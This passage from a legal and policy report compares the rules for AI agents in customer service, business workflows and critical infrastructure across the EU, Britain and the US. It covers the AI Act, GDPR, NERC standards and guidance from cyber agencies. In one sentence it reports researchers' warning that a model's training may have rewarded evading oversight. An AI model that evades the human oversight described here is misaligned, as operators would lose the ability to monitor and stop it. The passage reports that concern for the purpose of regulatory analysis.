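According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, the draft sets three conditions. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its deployer must be a company the government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. In the draft, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. Software used only for efficiency, cost reduction or cyber security doesn't count.

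| System | High-risk in the Commission's draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor that monitors a water supply | Yes |
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to monitor stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Demand forecasts for a grid with separate safety functions | No |
| Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |
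| Optimisation of a digital network's performance | No |

Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that the Commission considers only a system's intended purpose in this classification, so having a person involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. A decision-support tool, such as a grid anomaly detector that only alerts an operator, can therefore be high-risk. An agent that reroutes network traffic to improve performance may be outside the class, even though nobody approves its actions.

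The July amendment makes the boundary less clear. It excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or similar matters, but includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if the system was not intended to protect anything. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can therefore be a safety component solely because of what happens when it malfunctions.

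For example, energy-saving software for phone masts looks like network optimisation, but it could cause an emergency call to fail. The electricity supplier's disconnection agent has no safety purpose, but it can leave a dialysis patient without power. A regulator could argue from the amendment's wording that both are safety components, but probably neither is under the draft guidelines, which concentrate on protecting the infrastructure itself. A court may have to decide which interpretation is correct.

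The "critical entity" condition may also exclude a company that runs a virtual power plant of 500,000 home batteries, although its software could move as much power as a large power station. According to McCann FitzGerald, designated companies don't have to tell suppliers about their status, though they can demand compliance in their purchasing documents. A supplier may therefore not know that a customer is using its product as a high-risk system.

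### Duties and dates

| Duty | What the Act requires | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can monitor and stop it; the deployer assigns competent people with the authority to do so | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging | The system records events automatically; provider and deployer keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Incident reporting | The provider reports serious incidents within 15 days, or 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
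| Disclosure | The provider ensures that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

The first three duties apply only to high-risk systems, while disclosure applies to any AI system that interacts directly with people. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The amendment gave companies until December 2027 for the listed uses, such as infrastructure and recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. It didn't postpone incident reporting, but that duty has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply.

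Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, points out that the amendment also left the disclosure duty in place. Customer service agents in the EU are therefore already subject to it. Nannini and colleagues argue that the duty can extend beyond the person who instructs an agent to people who receive its emails, such as a supplier contacted by a customer's invoicing agent. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on disclosure, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

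The high-risk duties will not apply to many older systems. A system that reaches the market before December 2027 is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The cutoff applies to the first unit of a type and model sold or put into use, so a developer can keep selling an unchanged design for years. This gives a utility a reason to keep an old model when a better one is available. The amendment leaves open whether updating an agent's language model counts as a significant design change.

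Nannini and colleagues read the Act as requiring human oversight in proportion to the risk that remains after other safeguards. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, and reviewing actions afterwards may be enough when the company can reverse them. They think a person must be able to intervene in real time if an irreversible action, such as a change to a live database, leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They also warn that telling a model to accept oversight is not enough, because its training may have rewarded evasion.

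The Act is harder to apply to agents whose behaviour changes during use. A provider has to assess a high-risk system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Choosing from a documented list of tools is not such a change, but retraining the model on customers' conversations might be. The most difficult case is an agent that saves notes and gradually finds new ways to combine its tools, because there may be no single moment when it changed.

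Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent unless they can trace such changes. They wrote in April 2026, before the amendment, and describe the requirements as already binding. For the listed uses, their conclusion now holds only from December 2027.

Providers of infrastructure and recruitment systems can do the assessment themselves. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

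National authorities enforce most of the Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises a system instead if the same company or group develops both the system and its underlying model. It would supervise a shopping assistant that OpenAI built on its own model, but a national authority would presumably supervise Klarna's assistant, since Klarna and OpenAI are separate companies. National authorities supervise systems used in critical infrastructure even if the same company or group develops both the system and the model.

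The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but not when the AI falls in the infrastructure category. Even if the disconnection agent counted as a safety component, the household would have to look to other laws to challenge its decision.

### Reaching a person and contesting a decision

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them or the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer give their view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

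Cutting off a home's electricity is clearly significant, but many decisions by customer service agents fall outside the rule because, like refusing a £30 refund, they probably aren't. Involving an employee doesn't always exempt a decision from the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By similar reasoning, a company would struggle to call a decision human if its employee approves nearly everything the agent proposes.

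In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on AI agents. Nannini and colleagues describe it as the first guidance from an EU authority to focus on how agents work and not just on their outputs. The authority confirms that a company remains legally responsible for the personal data its agent handles, however autonomously the agent works.

Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies automate most decisions that significantly affect customers, provided they inform those customers and offer human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data. An agent that checks a medical register before disconnecting a home arguably makes such a decision, so the supplier may need an employee to make it instead. The EU's rules may change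 too. According to Freshfields, a separate package on data and cyber security is still being negotiated, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

Industry-specific rules can protect customers more directly. Licences require British electricity suppliers to take all reasonable steps in winter to avoid disconnecting homes where someone is disabled or chronically sick. The energy regulator, Ofgem, can fine a supplier that breaks this rule, whether a clerk or an AI agent ordered the disconnection.

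Some laws give customers access to a person before any significant decision. Since June 2026, people in the EU who buy financial services through online tools such as chatbots have had the right to human intervention before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, gives callers the right to speak to a person. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications, which must answer 95 per cent of such requests within three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

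Such a rule helps customers who get stuck in automated service reach an employee, but it doesn't guarantee that the employee can change what the agent decided. If the employee can't, the customer may be no better off, even if the company answers every call within three minutes.

Consumer law applies to AI agents even though it does not mention them. A British company breaks the law if it misleads customers, whether through an employee or through software. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover without going to court. Its 2026 guidance on AI agents explains how the law applies but adds no new duties.

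The United States has no comparable general right to reach a person. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

### Business agents outside the high-risk class

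The law sets the fewest requirements for ordinary business agents. If a manufacturer's agent pays a forged invoice, the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply, and the GDPR protects any personal data on the invoice but not the money.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law requires a company to show in advance that an agent outside the high-risk class is safe. The general product safety regulation probably doesn't extend to software on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software, but it deals with protection against attacks, not harm from an agent that is working normally. The manufacturer already has reason to avoid paying forged invoices, so the lack of such a requirement matters more when someone else bears the loss, such as a small supplier that an agent wrongly refuses to pay.

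Banks have stricter rules. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage the risks of their software, test it and report serious incidents. Their contracts with technology suppliers must also include certain terms. A company that sells an invoicing agent to a bank may therefore have to accept inspections that it could refuse if the customer were a manufacturer.

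### Reliability standards and control-room advice

Electricity companies had binding technical rules long before AI agents existed. In the United States, NERC's reliability standards became mandatory in 2007, after the 2003 blackout showed that voluntary ones were weak. FERC approves the standards, and the penalty for a violation can exceed $1 million a day.

The NERC standards mostly specify what operators must achieve and let them choose the technology. For example, transmission operators must ensure that the state of the network is assessed at least every 30 minutes, and they can use software to do this. But the people who run the grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate. The standards thus assume that a qualified person is in charge but do not specify which actions that person must approve.

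NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations discusses AI mainly as an aid to operators. Unlike NERC's standards, the paper is not binding. Those standards mainly cover the high-voltage grid, while state regulators oversee most local networks, which serve homes and their batteries.

A state regulator can audit utilities' use of AI without an AI law, as New York's 2026 audit shows. Such an audit can reveal which systems utilities use and what they record, but it changes little unless the regulator follows it with orders.

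In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires energy and telecommunications companies to manage cyber risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The directive covers attacks in which someone takes over an agent, and may also cover outages that an agent causes by mistake. For many infrastructure companies, this is the most relevant reporting duty until the AI Act's reporting duty takes effect.

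The most specific advice on AI in control systems is voluntary. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published four principles for using AI in operational technology. Under the principles, operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, assign responsibility and test the system, and build in oversight and fallback. They should also check whether an established tool would do the job before choosing a more complex one.

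The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because they can invent plausible but false information. Neither statement is a ban. If an AI system changes control logic itself, the agencies recommend safety thresholds or separate sensors that bring in a person when something looks wrong.

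They also prefer a design in which the control network sends data to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. An assistant that drafts plans for a dispatcher can work this way, but a system that operates switches can't, so following this advice would keep many AI systems in a decision-support role.

The principles also recommend that operators' contracts require suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. However, the agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems, so operators applying the principles have few detailed standards to work from.

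### Advice on agents and actual use

The five-country guidance of May 2026 from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners covers agents in any industry. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests they consider eliminating a low-value process instead of handing it to an agent.

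Taken literally, this advice rules out much of what companies already do. A refund agent reads customers' names, addresses and payment details, which are sensitive even when the refund is small. Screening job applicants and changing supplier records aren't low-risk either. Companies such as Klarna still use an assistant for refund requests, and several workflow platforms let agents finish tasks with no person involved.

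The agencies begin their guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They later recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. They apparently want companies to limit agents to low-risk tasks but expect many to go further. Those companies can still use the rest of the guidance, which is more practical than this opening advice.

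Practice in grid control rooms is closer to the agencies' advice, at least in the published examples from the agencies' own countries. ERCOT, for instance, lists no current use of machine learning to control equipment. The best-publicised systems that act on their own are in China, where this guidance has no official status.

Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that is also voluntary. The government expects companies to give agents real work and asks them to limit an agent's tools and access beforehand, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and help users understand what it can do. A company with a refund agent can follow this more easily than advice to avoid sensitive tasks altogether. But the framework lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, without giving a say to the customers who bear some of it.

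### The three sectors compared

The table covers mainly the EU, Britain and the United States.

| | Customer service | Business workflows | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in force | Disclose AI (EU); offer human review of significant automated decisions (EU and Britain) | Protect personal data (EU and Britain); manage and report software risks (EU financial firms) | Meet reliability standards (US); manage cyber risks and report incidents (EU) |
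| Duties to come | Access to a person by phone (Spain, late December 2026); oversight and logs for credit decisions (EU, December 2027) | Oversight and logs for recruitment and dismissal (EU, December 2027) | Oversight, logs and AI incident reports for safety components (EU, December 2027) |
| Regulators | Data protection, consumer and AI authorities | Data protection, financial and AI authorities | NERC, FERC and state regulators (US); cyber security and AI authorities (EU) |
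| Main gaps | Small refunds wrongly refused in large numbers; employees who can't change a decision | Payments, orders and deletions by agents outside the high-risk class | Software intended only to optimise; companies without "critical entity" status; older systems with unchanged designs |
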